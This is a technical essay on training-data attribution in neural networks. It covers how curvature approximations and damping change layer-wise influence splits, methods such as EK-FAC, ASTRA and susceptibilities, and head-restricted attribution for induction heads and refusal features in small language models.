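A toy network, not meant to model any real one, illustrates how the curvature approximation can change a split. Its output is $f = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. The loss is half the squared error, and the mean of $x^2$ over the training data is 1. The extra training example has $x = 1$ and a target one unit above the current output. The query is the output for $x = 1$.

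The output has slope $w_2 = 3$ in the first weight and slope $w_1 = 1$ in the second, so the curvature matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives each layer's contribution under several methods. The last column shows the same calculation with the two weights swapped, so that $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total | Split | Split after swap |
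|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90/10 | 10/90 |
| Full curvature, equal damping near zero | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 90/10 | 10/90 |
| Block-diagonal, damping near zero | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Block-diagonal, damping of 1 in both layers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 64/36 | 36/64 |
| Block-diagonal, damping a tenth of each layer's curvature | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
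| First Adam-like step (in units of the step size) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75/25 | 25/75 |

The right total for a small extra weight on the example is 1, because the average loss has a curvature of 1 in the output and the example's loss has a gradient of magnitude 1 there. The block-diagonal method with almost no damping gives 2. It computes each layer's update as if the other layer were fixed, so each update is large enough to produce the whole change in the output, and the sum counts that change twice. Heo and colleagues describe a similar double count among training examples, where adding two near-duplicates has roughly the effect of adding one, but the usual sum counts both in full.

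The Adam optimizer divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same distance. When the two weights move equally, their effects on the output are proportional to their slopes, 3 and 1, which gives a 75/25 split.

Swapping the weights leaves the function unchanged, since $1 \times 3$ and $3 \times 1$ are both 3. But under the dot product, the swap reduces the first layer's share of the influence from 90 to 10 per cent. In the fifth row, which follows the damping rule of Grosse and colleagues, each layer's share is 50 per cent both before and after the swap.

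### Why no split is the correct one

It would be natural to take the second row as the truth, since it uses the full curvature and has the right total. But the full curvature doesn't determine the split here. To raise the output by 1, the weights have to move so that

$$3\,\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2 = 1$$

Moving only the first weight, by one third, satisfies this and gives the first layer all the credit. So does moving only the second weight, by 1, but then all the credit goes to the second layer. Both changes, and every weighted average of them, fit the training data equally well to first order.

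Damping breaks the tie. An equal penalty on both weights favours the shortest movement, which is 0.3 and 0.1, and this produces 90/10. If we keep the full curvature but set each layer's damping to a tenth of its own curvature, the matrix to invert becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9.9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and each layer contributes 0.476. The total is 0.95, close to the correct value, and the split is 50/50. Putting the cross-layer curvature back has removed the double count but hasn't changed the split at all. A comparison between block-diagonal and full curvature would therefore mislead if the damping rule changed at the same time.

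There may still be a definite answer for one particular training run. We could train the network with either plain gradient descent or Adam and record how far each weight moved in response to the example. The two optimizers would produce different records, and an influence function calculated from the final weights contains neither. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a related gap for fine-tuning, where the final weights depend heavily on which of many possible solutions the optimizer tends to reach. Current influence methods don't model that tendency.

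The 50/50 split stays the same when we rescale the weights without changing the network's function. That stability is a reasonable thing to want from a measure, but the split discards the fact that the first weight has three times as much leverage over the output as the second. Larger networks can also be rescaled without changing their outputs. In a network whose activation function is ReLU, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, we can multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, and every output stays the same.

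The split also stays even with more layers. For a chain of $L$ weights multiplied together, the undamped block-diagonal method gives every layer a contribution of exactly 1, whatever the weights are, so the total is $L$. Grosse and colleagues found that average influence is spread nearly evenly over the depth of their largest model. Some of that evenness could come from the rescaling of each layer rather than from what the layers learned.

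### From two weights to wide layers

The small network exaggerates the problem. Each of its layers has only one weight, so the query and training gradients can differ only in size or sign. Once the curvature correction removes the differences in size between layers, nothing distinguishes the layers. A real layer has millions of weights, so two gradients in it can point in nearly the same direction or be almost unrelated.

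Still, one part of the result carries over exactly. If we set a layer's damping in proportion to the mean eigenvalue of its curvature block, the layer's term doesn't depend on the overall size of its gradients. Suppose we reparameterize a wide layer so that all its gradients become $c$ times as large. Its curvature block and damping both grow by a factor of $c^2$. The layer's term multiplies two gradients by the inverse of the damped curvature, so the factors cancel. The term still depends on how the query and training gradients line up with each other and with the layer's curvature.

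We can also calculate what a typical term should be in a simple case. Take texts whose next tokens come from the model's own predictions, and compute the influence of each text on itself. If $e_k$ are the eigenvalues of the layer's curvature block, the average contribution of the layer is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\ell^\top (G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1} r_\ell\right] = \sum_k \frac{e_k}{e_k+\lambda_\ell}$$

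Each direction adds nearly 1 if its curvature is far above the damping and nearly 0 if it is far below, so the layer's average term is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the damping.

For example, if a layer has four directions with curvatures 10, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 3, the damping is 0.3, and the sum is about 2.5. Multiplying all the curvatures by 100 doesn't change the sum. If the curvature is instead 3 in every direction, the mean is the same but the sum is about 3.6. The layers of a transformer usually have matrices of the same shape. If their curvature is also distributed in much the same way, a text's influence on itself will average about the same in each layer, whatever the layer does.

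The published average covers the influence of the top 500 texts on separate queries, so it isn't of this kind, and the formula doesn't automatically produce a flat profile. Two layers of equal size could still have different terms if the query and the top texts resembled each other more in one layer than in the other. But the calculation does undermine the inference that all layers matter equally for learning because the average is flat.

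The double count should also be smaller in wide layers. It reaches a factor of two in the small network because the two weights affect the output in exactly the same way. The error would be smaller if the layers' effects overlapped only partly, and zero if they didn't overlap.

#### Differences between queries

Rescaling is a much weaker explanation for profiles that differ from one query to another, because multiplying each layer by a fixed factor can't create a difference between queries that wasn't already there. Suppose a factual query has contributions of 10 in the middle layers and 30 in the upper layers, and a translation query has 30 and 10. If a method divides everything in the upper layers by 3, the factual query has 10 and 10, and the translation query has 30 and 3.3. Both profiles shift towards the middle, but the ratio of middle to upper contributions is still nine times higher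 for the translation query than for the factual one.

The contrast between kinds of query is therefore better evidence than the height of any single profile. The curvature correction could still affect this contrast, because it raises flat directions relative to steep ones within a layer, and two queries can depend on different directions.

The curvature along a direction is an average over a sample of ordinary text. Directions that matter mainly for rarer material, perhaps code or Mandarin, would tend to have low average curvature, so the correction would enlarge their contributions. If middle layers keep such directions more separate from common ones than the outer layers do, the correction would push the profiles of queries about such material towards the middle. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by computing the profiles for the same texts and queries with both EK-FAC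 and the plain gradient dot product, and seeing whether the contrast remains.

### Measuring the error of each approximation

Hong and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could calculate the exact Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons with tanh, a smooth activation function, to recognize handwritten digits, using 1,617 training images of 8 by 8 pixels. They then replaced the Hessian with the usual approximations one at a time: first the Gauss-Newton matrix, then its block-diagonal version, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction.

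They measured two things after each replacement. To get the approximation error, they multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. A perfect inverse would return the same gradient.

The second measure, the linear datamodelling score, compares influence scores with the results of actual retraining. For one setting, this took 5,000 training runs, with 50 networks trained on each of 100 random halves of the training set. The score is the rank correlation between the measured effects on a query and the effects predicted by summing the influence scores of the examples in each half.

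Better approximations generally had less error and predicted retraining better. The next table shows the percentage of the total decline from the Hessian to K-FAC that came from each step, in networks with eight layers of 16 units. Each cell lists the values after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Step | Share of the added error | Share of the lost retraining score |
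|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 / 2.6 / 0.04 | 71.6 / 19.4 / 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7 / 12.6 / 8.3 | 13.1 / 26.3 / 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6 / 26.8 / 50.7 | −2.3 / 30.4 / 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 / 58.1 / 41.0 | 17.6 / 24.0 / 39.2 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the factorization within layers causes most of the harm, which is right if harm is measured by error. Dropping the eigenvalue correction accounts for 60.2, 58.1 and 41.0 per cent of the gap, while removing the curvature between layers accounts for at most 12.6 per cent here.

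The results after 1,000 epochs, in the right-hand column, are less reassuring because removing the cross-layer curvature causes the largest single loss in the retraining score, although it adds only 8.3 per cent of the error. The methods score similarly by then, so this is a large share of a small loss, and the estimates are noisy. But the result shows that a modest error in the matrix can make attribution much worse.

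The last row also does not apply to the profiles of large language models, because Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC. Without that row, the block-diagonal step accounts for about 17, 30 and 14 per cent of the remaining error at the three stages, and about 16, 35 and 77 per cent of the remaining loss in the retraining score.

#### The effect of depth

The block-diagonal step accounted for 6.6 per cent of the error in networks of depth 1, 9.2 per cent at depth 4 and 12.6 per cent at depth 8. Hong and colleagues also measured the cross-layer part of the Gauss-Newton matrix directly, by dividing the size of its off-diagonal blocks by the size of the whole matrix. This ratio rose strongly with depth and fell slightly during training. The trend with depth is a reason for concern because large language models have dozens of layers, but results from at most eight tiny layers are a poor basis for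 predicting how large the effect would be in those models.

Width had some effect too. In networks of depth 1, the block-diagonal step accounted for about 20 per cent of the error at widths of 32, 64 and 128, compared with 6.6 per cent at width 16.

The ratio of matrix sizes also has a weakness as a guide to layer splits, because it can be small even when there is a serious double count. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 3 give a ratio of 0.42. Changing them to 0.3 and 10 leaves the function the same but lowers the ratio to 0.04, because one diagonal entry is now so large that it dominates the matrix. The two layers are still as interchangeable as before, and the undamped block-diagonal method still gives a total of 2 where the right answer is 1.

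Hong and colleagues used no damping. They ignored directions with an eigenvalue below 0.0001 in absolute value and inverted the rest exactly. Grosse and colleagues damped much more heavily, which limits movement in flat directions, so the shares in the table might be quite different under the latter settings.

#### Models with many possible outputs

Some theory suggests that blocks of weights decouple when a model chooses between many outputs. Hong and colleagues describe a mathematical result for linear models and networks with one hidden layer, both at random initialization. As the number of classes grows, the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian become vanishingly small compared with the diagonal ones. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so its Hessian might be much closer to block-diagonal than that of a network that recognizes ten digits.

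An intuitive reason is that each output has its own row of weights in the last layer. Changing one row affects only one output, while a change lower down affects all of them, so neither change can reproduce much of the other's effect. Two middle layers of a deep transformer both affect every output, so they may not separate in the same way. The result is also about untrained networks, and many couplings can add up even when each is negligible.

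An older argument is that with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the couplings approach zero as the model becomes confident, because they contain a factor $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of an output. But if we give the two-weight network a two-class output with this loss, the same factor multiplies all four entries of its Gauss-Newton matrix, so the layers remain just as strongly coupled relative to their own curvature.

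#### What the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out

The Gauss-Newton approximation, which comes before the block-diagonal one, can also remove interactions between layers. Hong and colleagues note that in ReLU networks, the output curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits can be nonzero only between layers. The two-weight network has the same property, because its output is linear in either weight alone, but the effect of changing $w_1$ depends on $w_2$.

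This omitted part shrinks as the model comes to fit its training data, which may explain why the Gauss-Newton step accounts for 71.6 per cent of the lost retraining score after 10 epochs and only 5.2 per cent after 1,000. Language models never fit their pretraining text perfectly, so some of the omitted part probably remains. Grosse and colleagues warn that a method based on the Gauss-Newton matrix can't represent learning in which several weight matrices must change together in a nonlinear way. They mention work from 2023 that avoids this limitation, but so far only for ReLU perceptrons.

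### Restoring the curvature between layers

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, offer a practical way to put the missing terms back. Their algorithm, ASTRA, never builds the full curvature matrix. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it repeatedly:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \alpha\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)\,v_k - \nabla f\right]$$

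Here $v_k$ is the current estimate of the query gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature, $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket measures how far $v_k$ is from solving the problem with the full Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Derivatives on a small batch of data are enough to compute $G v_k$, which includes the interactions between all the layers.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression and image datasets and on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used the same kind of retraining score as Hong and colleagues, which required fine-tuning 1,000 models for GPT-2. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings, usually after fewer than 200 steps. Its retraining scores were around 0.5 in many settings and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the influence scores of several models.

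The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image network, where the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues attribute this to additional assumptions that EK-FAC makes for convolutions, for example that gradients at different places in an image are uncorrelated. ASTRA removes these assumptions together with the assumptions of independence within and between layers, so we can't tell from its gain how much the cross-layer curvature contributes.

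A layer profile from ASTRA can also be inaccurate even when the total score is accurate. In the two-weight network, the block-diagonal starting point has contributions of 1 and 1. One correction with a step size of 0.5 reduces them to 0.5 and 0.5, so the total is right but the split is still 50/50. With equal damping of 0.01 in both layers, the split eventually reaches 90/10 by moving along a direction in which one weight rises, the other falls and the output stays the same. Only the damping acts along this direction, so progress is very slow. With a step size of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used in several experiments, 200 steps would bring the total within 2 per cent of its final value but move the split only about one per cent of the way.

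Anyone who draws layer profiles with such a method should therefore check that the profile has stopped changing. Stopping an iterative method early can also alter the profile through a damping effect. Wang and colleagues show that ending the ordinary version of the iteration after $J$ steps acts like additional damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, which mostly affects directions of low curvature.

When Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions in networks trained on images of digits and clothing, the influence scores predicted the results of retraining much less well. The low-curvature directions they dropped are also where the choice of damping has the most effect. Much of an influence score's accuracy therefore depends on the part of the calculation that the damping rule can most easily shift between layers.

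### What the validation covered

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function on total scores only. For the small datasets, they used networks with two hidden layers and a convolutional network with 20 layers. For each of ten random test points, they estimated the influence of 500 training examples, found the response to each example directly by optimizing the objective that defines that response, and correlated the two. They then averaged the ten correlations. For the 810-million-parameter language model, they used five queries and approximated the response with many steps of Adam.

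EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, which keeps the cross-layer curvature terms that EK-FAC drops. This suggests that dropping them adds little error to the total score, or at least no more than LiSSA's own errors do.

But the correlation that Grosse and colleagues used doesn't change if we multiply all the scores by the same number. If the block-diagonal approximation doubled every score, as it does in the two-weight network, EK-FAC would still have a perfect correlation.

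They ran a similar comparison to test the extra approximation in their largest model, where they divided each curvature factor into two blocks. Dividing the factors this way on the 810-million-parameter model lowered the correlation with ordinary EK-FAC scores only slightly. This comparison also used total scores, so it doesn't show whether the influence moved from one layer to another.

Comparing layer profiles under block-diagonal and full curvature on the same model would show how much of the split comes from the approximation. Grosse et al., Hong et al. and Wang et al. don't report this comparison, and base their conclusions on total scores or on errors in the curvature matrix. Both sides of the comparison would need the same queries, training texts, weights and damping, since changing any of these could also shift the profile.

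With full curvature, the researchers would also have to decide whether to credit each cross term to the layer that moves or to the layer that the training text pushes. ASTRA normally starts from the query gradient, which credits the layer that the text pushes. Crediting the layer that moves requires a separate calculation for each training text, which would be feasible for 50 texts but not for 10 million. If the two methods gave very different profiles, that alone would show that the layers interact too strongly for a single profile to be meaningful.

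Hong and colleagues' networks would be a good place to start. The eight-layer version has roughly 3,000 weights, so its full curvature matrix fits easily in memory and no iterative method is necessary. GPT-2 would be the next step, because Wang and colleagues have already run ASTRA on it. If a translation query leaned towards the middle layers under both kinds of curvature, the approximation would be a much less likely explanation. If the flat average turned into a peak or a slope under full curvature, the evenness that Grosse and colleagues reported would be at least partly due to the approximation.

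They may also be able to run one version of the test without inverting anything. Each time they optimized the proximal Bregman objective for a training example, they obtained a new set of weights. Multiplying the change in each layer's weights by the query gradient for that layer gives an estimate of how much that change affected the answer. They could compare these estimates, which would include the interactions between layers, directly with the EK-FAC contributions.

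## Can influence restricted to one component find the data that builds it?

A layer profile is hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what a given layer should learn from a text. Some attention heads are better test cases because they do one known job, and researchers can measure how well they do it during training. If the influence term for such a head identifies the texts that build it, removing those texts should slow the head's development. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried this with two kinds of head in small language models.

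### Induction heads and previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. An induction head raises the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

The induction head relies on the previous-token head, which is in a lower layer. The previous-token head records at the position of B that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies B into the prediction.

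An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices (V and O) determine what it adds to the residual stream.

To measure induction, Chen and colleagues draw 8 to 20 random tokens and repeat the sequence once. The induction score is the average attention from tokens in the second copy to the token that followed their first occurrence. In Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, the score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, mostly between training steps 1,200 and 2,000.

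### Scoring texts for a single head

The method works like this:

1. Choose a head with a high induction or previous-token score, and find the training steps during which that score rises.
2. Keep only the weights of this head, $\theta_h$, and ignore gradients everywhere else.
3. Replace the query's log-probability with a probe, a differentiable measure of the head's function. For an induction head, the probe is the amount that the head's output adds directly to the score of the correct next token in random repeated sequences. For a previous-token head, it is the average attention to the preceding token.
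4. Fit the EK-FAC curvature for these weights alone and invert it.
5. Compute the score of every training text from the chosen steps:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

A positive score means more training on the text should improve the head's performance on the probe. The formula is the same as for a layer's contribution, with a head in place of the layer and a probe in place of the query.

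The block-diagonal problem returns inside the head. Only the product of Q and K affects attention, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Chen and colleagues therefore treat Q and K as a single block and keep the curvature between them. For induction heads they set the curvature between this block, V and O to zero and add three terms:

$$I_h(z) = I_{QK}(z) + I_V(z) + I_O(z)$$

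They argue that the interactions they leave out are negligible. But V and O act one after the other, like the two weights in the toy network of the previous section, and such weights can be strongly coupled.

### Removing and repeating the texts

Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models and scored every text in the window of steps that they had chosen for each head. They then trained again with the highest-scoring texts either removed or duplicated. To remove a text, they masked its gradient, so that it no longer changed the weights. To duplicate texts, they inserted the extra copies at one point in training, such as step 900 for Pythia-14M. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of random texts. These are the numbers for the induction heads:

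| Model | Training steps | Texts scored | Texts removed | Texts duplicated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

They describe these as interventions on at most 10 per cent of the texts, which is right except for duplication in Pythia-160M, which affects 12 per cent.

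Removing the selected texts made both kinds of head emerge later or more weakly, and duplicating the texts made the heads emerge sooner. Doing the same to random texts had little effect. This is stronger evidence than layer profiles provide, because the researchers used the restricted score to predict a change in the network and then produced that change by altering the training data.

Chen and colleagues plot these results as curves without tabulating effect sizes, but they give figures for a follow-up experiment with synthetic texts. They had a language model extract templates from the 2,000 texts with the highest scores in Pythia-14M and write programs that generate new texts from the templates. Inserting these texts raised Pythia-14M's induction score at the end of the training window by 12 per cent, from 0.432 to 0.485. The increases in the three larger models were between 10 and 16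 per cent. In Pythia-160M, templates from Pythia-14M worked better than templates from Pythia-160M, which raised the score by only 3 per cent.

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed texts, duplicated them or left the data alone. This suggests that the removed texts mainly affect how fast the circuit forms, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary for it. In another run, the induction score still rose after the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95 per cent of the texts in the window. The model seems able to learn the function from a great deal of ordinary text, though it learns faster from some texts than others.

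#### What the selected texts look like

The highest-scoring texts are full of repetition. They include XML files that define one colour after another in nearly identical blocks, LaTeX documents, database records and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. This fits the head's function, since repeated sequences give it many chances to copy. The top tenth of positively scored texts contributes up to half of the total influence.

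Chen and colleagues checked whether a simple search for repeated phrases might have found the same texts. They compared the selected texts with a control group matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy (a measure of how varied the tokens are) and subject area. Duplicating the selected texts still had the largest effect on the induction head, so the score contains some information beyond these properties, although a more elaborate measure of repetition might work as well as the score.

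They also scored texts for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain these models. The highest-scoring texts for these models tend to repeat a structure more than exact words, as in a list of months with a number after each.

#### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of the text to improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues measure it by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens from the loss on the 500th token. The result is usually negative, and a lower value means the model uses the context better.

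Removing the texts selected for an induction head weakened both induction and in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened both. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and earlier experiments showed that disabling these heads impairs it. Chen and colleagues present their result as causal evidence for this link, but acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

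One such factor is that the selected texts train the whole network. A page of repetitive XML may also train other heads and MLPs to use context, so some of the improvement in in-context learning could come from them rather than the induction head.

### Does restricting the weights improve the search?

The method replaces the query in an ordinary influence score with a probe and drops every weight outside the head. Either change could explain why the retraining tests succeeded. Separating their effects requires computing the score with the same probe and all the weights, and Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

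Their closest control uses a different probe, which measures only whether the induction head attends to the right position. Duplicating the texts selected this way had a weaker effect, and they conclude that V and O matter for finding the right texts. However, a head's attention doesn't depend on its own V and O matrices, so the attention probe has zero gradient with respect to them. The control therefore changes the probe and removes V and O from the score at the same time.

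The original induction probe already restricts the score considerably, because it measures what one head adds directly to the prediction. That contribution depends mainly on the head's own weights, the layers below that supply its input, and the final matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions. Other heads in the same layer and all MLPs above the head have no effect on the probe. With block-diagonal curvature, a score over all the weights would mostly add terms for the layers below.

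Those terms could still change the ranking. Suppose an XML file has a term of 4 in the induction head and 1 in the layers below, and a short story has terms of 3 and 5. The XML file ranks first by the restricted score, but the story ranks first by the total, 8 to 5, perhaps because it does more to train the previous-token head that the induction head relies on. Only retraining on the texts each ranking selects would show which set makes induction emerge sooner.

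Chen and colleagues leave out these indirect effects because including them would mix a text's influence on the previous-token head with its influence on the induction head. The restriction also saves compute, which may justify it even if it doesn't improve the ranking. Tracing took 12 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### A type of function or a place?

In Pythia-14M, the texts with the highest influence scores for three induction heads overlapped heavily, and overlapped much less with the top texts for three heads that don't perform induction. When Chen and colleagues took the 100,000 highest-scoring texts for one induction head and scored them for every head in the model, the scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most others. Some of that gap may reflect the size of the gradients, since a probe for copying probably responds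 weakly to small changes in a head that doesn't copy.

The retraining results are consistent with the scores. Removing or duplicating texts selected for a single induction head also changed the other induction heads, so these texts can't be used to weaken one head alone. The restricted score therefore identifies data for a type of function more clearly than data for a specific component.

During an intervention on Pythia-160M, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. In Pythia-14M, the changes were at most about 0.1 and mostly went in the same direction for all heads. If induction can move between heads in a model the size of Pythia-160M, a score tied to one head's weights may identify its location for only part of training.

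The interventions also can't show where the selected texts act, because masking a text's gradient stops it from changing any weight in the network. A more specific test would mask the texts' gradients only in the chosen head and let them train everything else. If the head emerged as slowly as it did after complete removal, the texts must act mainly through the head's own weights. If it emerged on time, they probably help by training other components, such as the previous-token head. Chen and colleagues already mask gradients text by text, so this would be a small change to their procedure.

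### Two paths to a refusal

Many behaviours have no known head to start from. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) look instead for the data that shape a simple model of the behaviour. They study when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request.

They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the network's internal state at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable kind of content. From 12,288 features at layer 10, they keep the 75 whose average activity differs most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Then they use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't":

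$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ gives the feature activities for one request, $Y$ contains the log-probabilities, and $W$ has one coefficient per feature.

To score a training example, they take one gradient step on it and measure how $X$ and $Y$ change for the evaluation requests. The change in the coefficients is approximately

$$\Delta W \approx \frac{\partial W}{\partial X}\,\Delta X + \frac{\partial W}{\partial Y}\,\Delta Y$$

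The two terms are the feature-activation path and the output path. For example, suppose a single feature has an activity of 2 on a single request, the log-probability is −20, and there is no penalty on the coefficient, so the coefficient is −10. If training raises the log-probability to −19, the coefficient becomes −9.5, and if training instead raises the activity to 2.1, it becomes about −9.52. The two changes affect the coefficient almost equally, although raising the log-probability changes how often the model refuses and raising the activity changes only how it represents the request.

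The feature path gives some information about where the data acts, because the network's state at layer 10 depends only on weights up to that layer. But $\Delta Y$ is the total change in refusal, including any effect the changed features have on later layers, so the two paths don't divide the influence into a part below layer 10 and a part above it. One could measure that division by combining the updated lower layers with the old upper layers, and the old lower layers with the updated upper layers, then recording how often each combination refuses.

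Habibi and colleagues scored 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature they examined responds to requests to characterize religious or ethnic groups. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activity by about the same amount, but the refusals had more influence on its coefficient because they raised the log-probability of "I can't" more.

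The regression is a rough model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, with 63.9 per cent against 50.0. Most of the largest coefficients are negative, which Habibi and colleagues attribute partly to gaps in the model's safety training. Some of this is probably because log-probabilities are never positive, feature activities are never negative, and the regression has no constant term to absorb the average.

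They also used the scores to find training examples that mainly affected the wrong features, such as a refusal that made the model less willing to answer general questions. The next table shows how well fine-tuned versions of the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests, according to another language model that judged 200 of their replies.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 0.850 |
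| All 200 examples | 0.795 |
| Examples removed by a numerical rule | 0.800 |
| Examples removed after human review | 0.840 |

Removing examples by the numerical rule alone hardly helped. Most of the gain came when people read the flagged examples and decided which to remove, but accuracy still stayed just below the original model's. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't", the model trained after human review did best.

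Habibi and colleagues point out that they did not compare these results with removing random examples, used only one random seed, and used overlapping requests for selection and evaluation. Chen and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because they included matched random controls.

### Sampling instead of inverting the curvature

Another family of methods avoids inverting a curvature matrix. Imagine moving the weights at random around their trained values, in such a way that settings with a high loss are rare. The weights wander far along flat directions and stay close along steep ones, so the spread of the samples contains the information that the inverse curvature would supply. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use this to define influence as a covariance:

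$$I_f(z) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(\theta),\, L(z,\theta)\right)$$

A training text has a positive influence on the answer if the answer becomes more likely whenever the loss on that text falls. The covariance that measures this influence approaches the ordinary influence function for a large dataset and a model with a single well-behaved minimum. It also makes sense when the curvature matrix has no inverse and when training is still far from a minimum.

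Researchers draw the samples by taking gradient steps with added noise. They also penalize distance from the trained weights. This penalty plays much the same role as damping, so they still have to choose how strong to make it.

If all the weights move together, the samples reflect the interactions between layers that the block-diagonal approximation drops. But the covariance is then a single number for the whole network and does not automatically split by layer. To study one component, researchers have to let only that component's weights move.

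### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) restrict influence to one component using a quantity they call a susceptibility. It estimates how the component would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. To compute it, they vary only the component's weights, record the rise in the model's overall loss, and take the covariance of this rise with the loss on the chosen token.

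Suppose a component has one weight, and moving it by 1 in either direction raises the overall loss by 1. The loss on three tokens changes as follows.

| Change in the weight | Overall loss | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Negative covariance with the overall loss | | −0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |

Disturbing the component makes token A harder to predict, so the component seems to help predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. Disturbing the component also makes token C easier to predict, which they call suppression.

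Token B shows how a susceptibility differs from a layer contribution. Its loss has a slope at the trained weights, so training on it would move the weight, and it could have a large influence score. But its susceptibility is zero because the changes in its loss on either side of that point cancel. The losses of tokens A and C have no slope there, so those tokens would have no influence through this weight. Near a minimum, a susceptibility mainly reflects whether disturbing a component hurts or helps the prediction of a token.

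Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They built a table of susceptibilities with a row for each sampled token and a column for each head, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. The strongest pattern is nearly the same for all heads. It separates tokens that start words from tokens that end them, and accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the lower layer and 99 per cent in the upper one.

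The next pattern separates the heads of the induction circuit, including the previous-token heads, from all the others. Earlier work had identified the same heads with a different method. The pattern accounts for 1.8 per cent of the variation in the lower layer and 0.4 per cent in the upper one, but it appears in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. So the method can locate a known circuit, though the heads in a layer share nearly all of their response to a token.

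*Patterning* (2026) collects a token's susceptibilities for many components into a vector, which estimates how the model's structure would change if the token were given more weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to preference data, aiming to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Both methods depend on good sampling, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. Both also need separate samples for each component, which takes a lot of computation in a large network.

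### When the data acts

Lee and colleagues apply sampling to the whole network at successive checkpoints, so their method shows when training data has influence but not which component it affects. They expect influence to peak, and sometimes to change sign, when a model moves between stages of learning. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds a related pattern for individual heads. The susceptibilities for induction patterns stay small until about step 2,000, then grow slowly before starting to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000.

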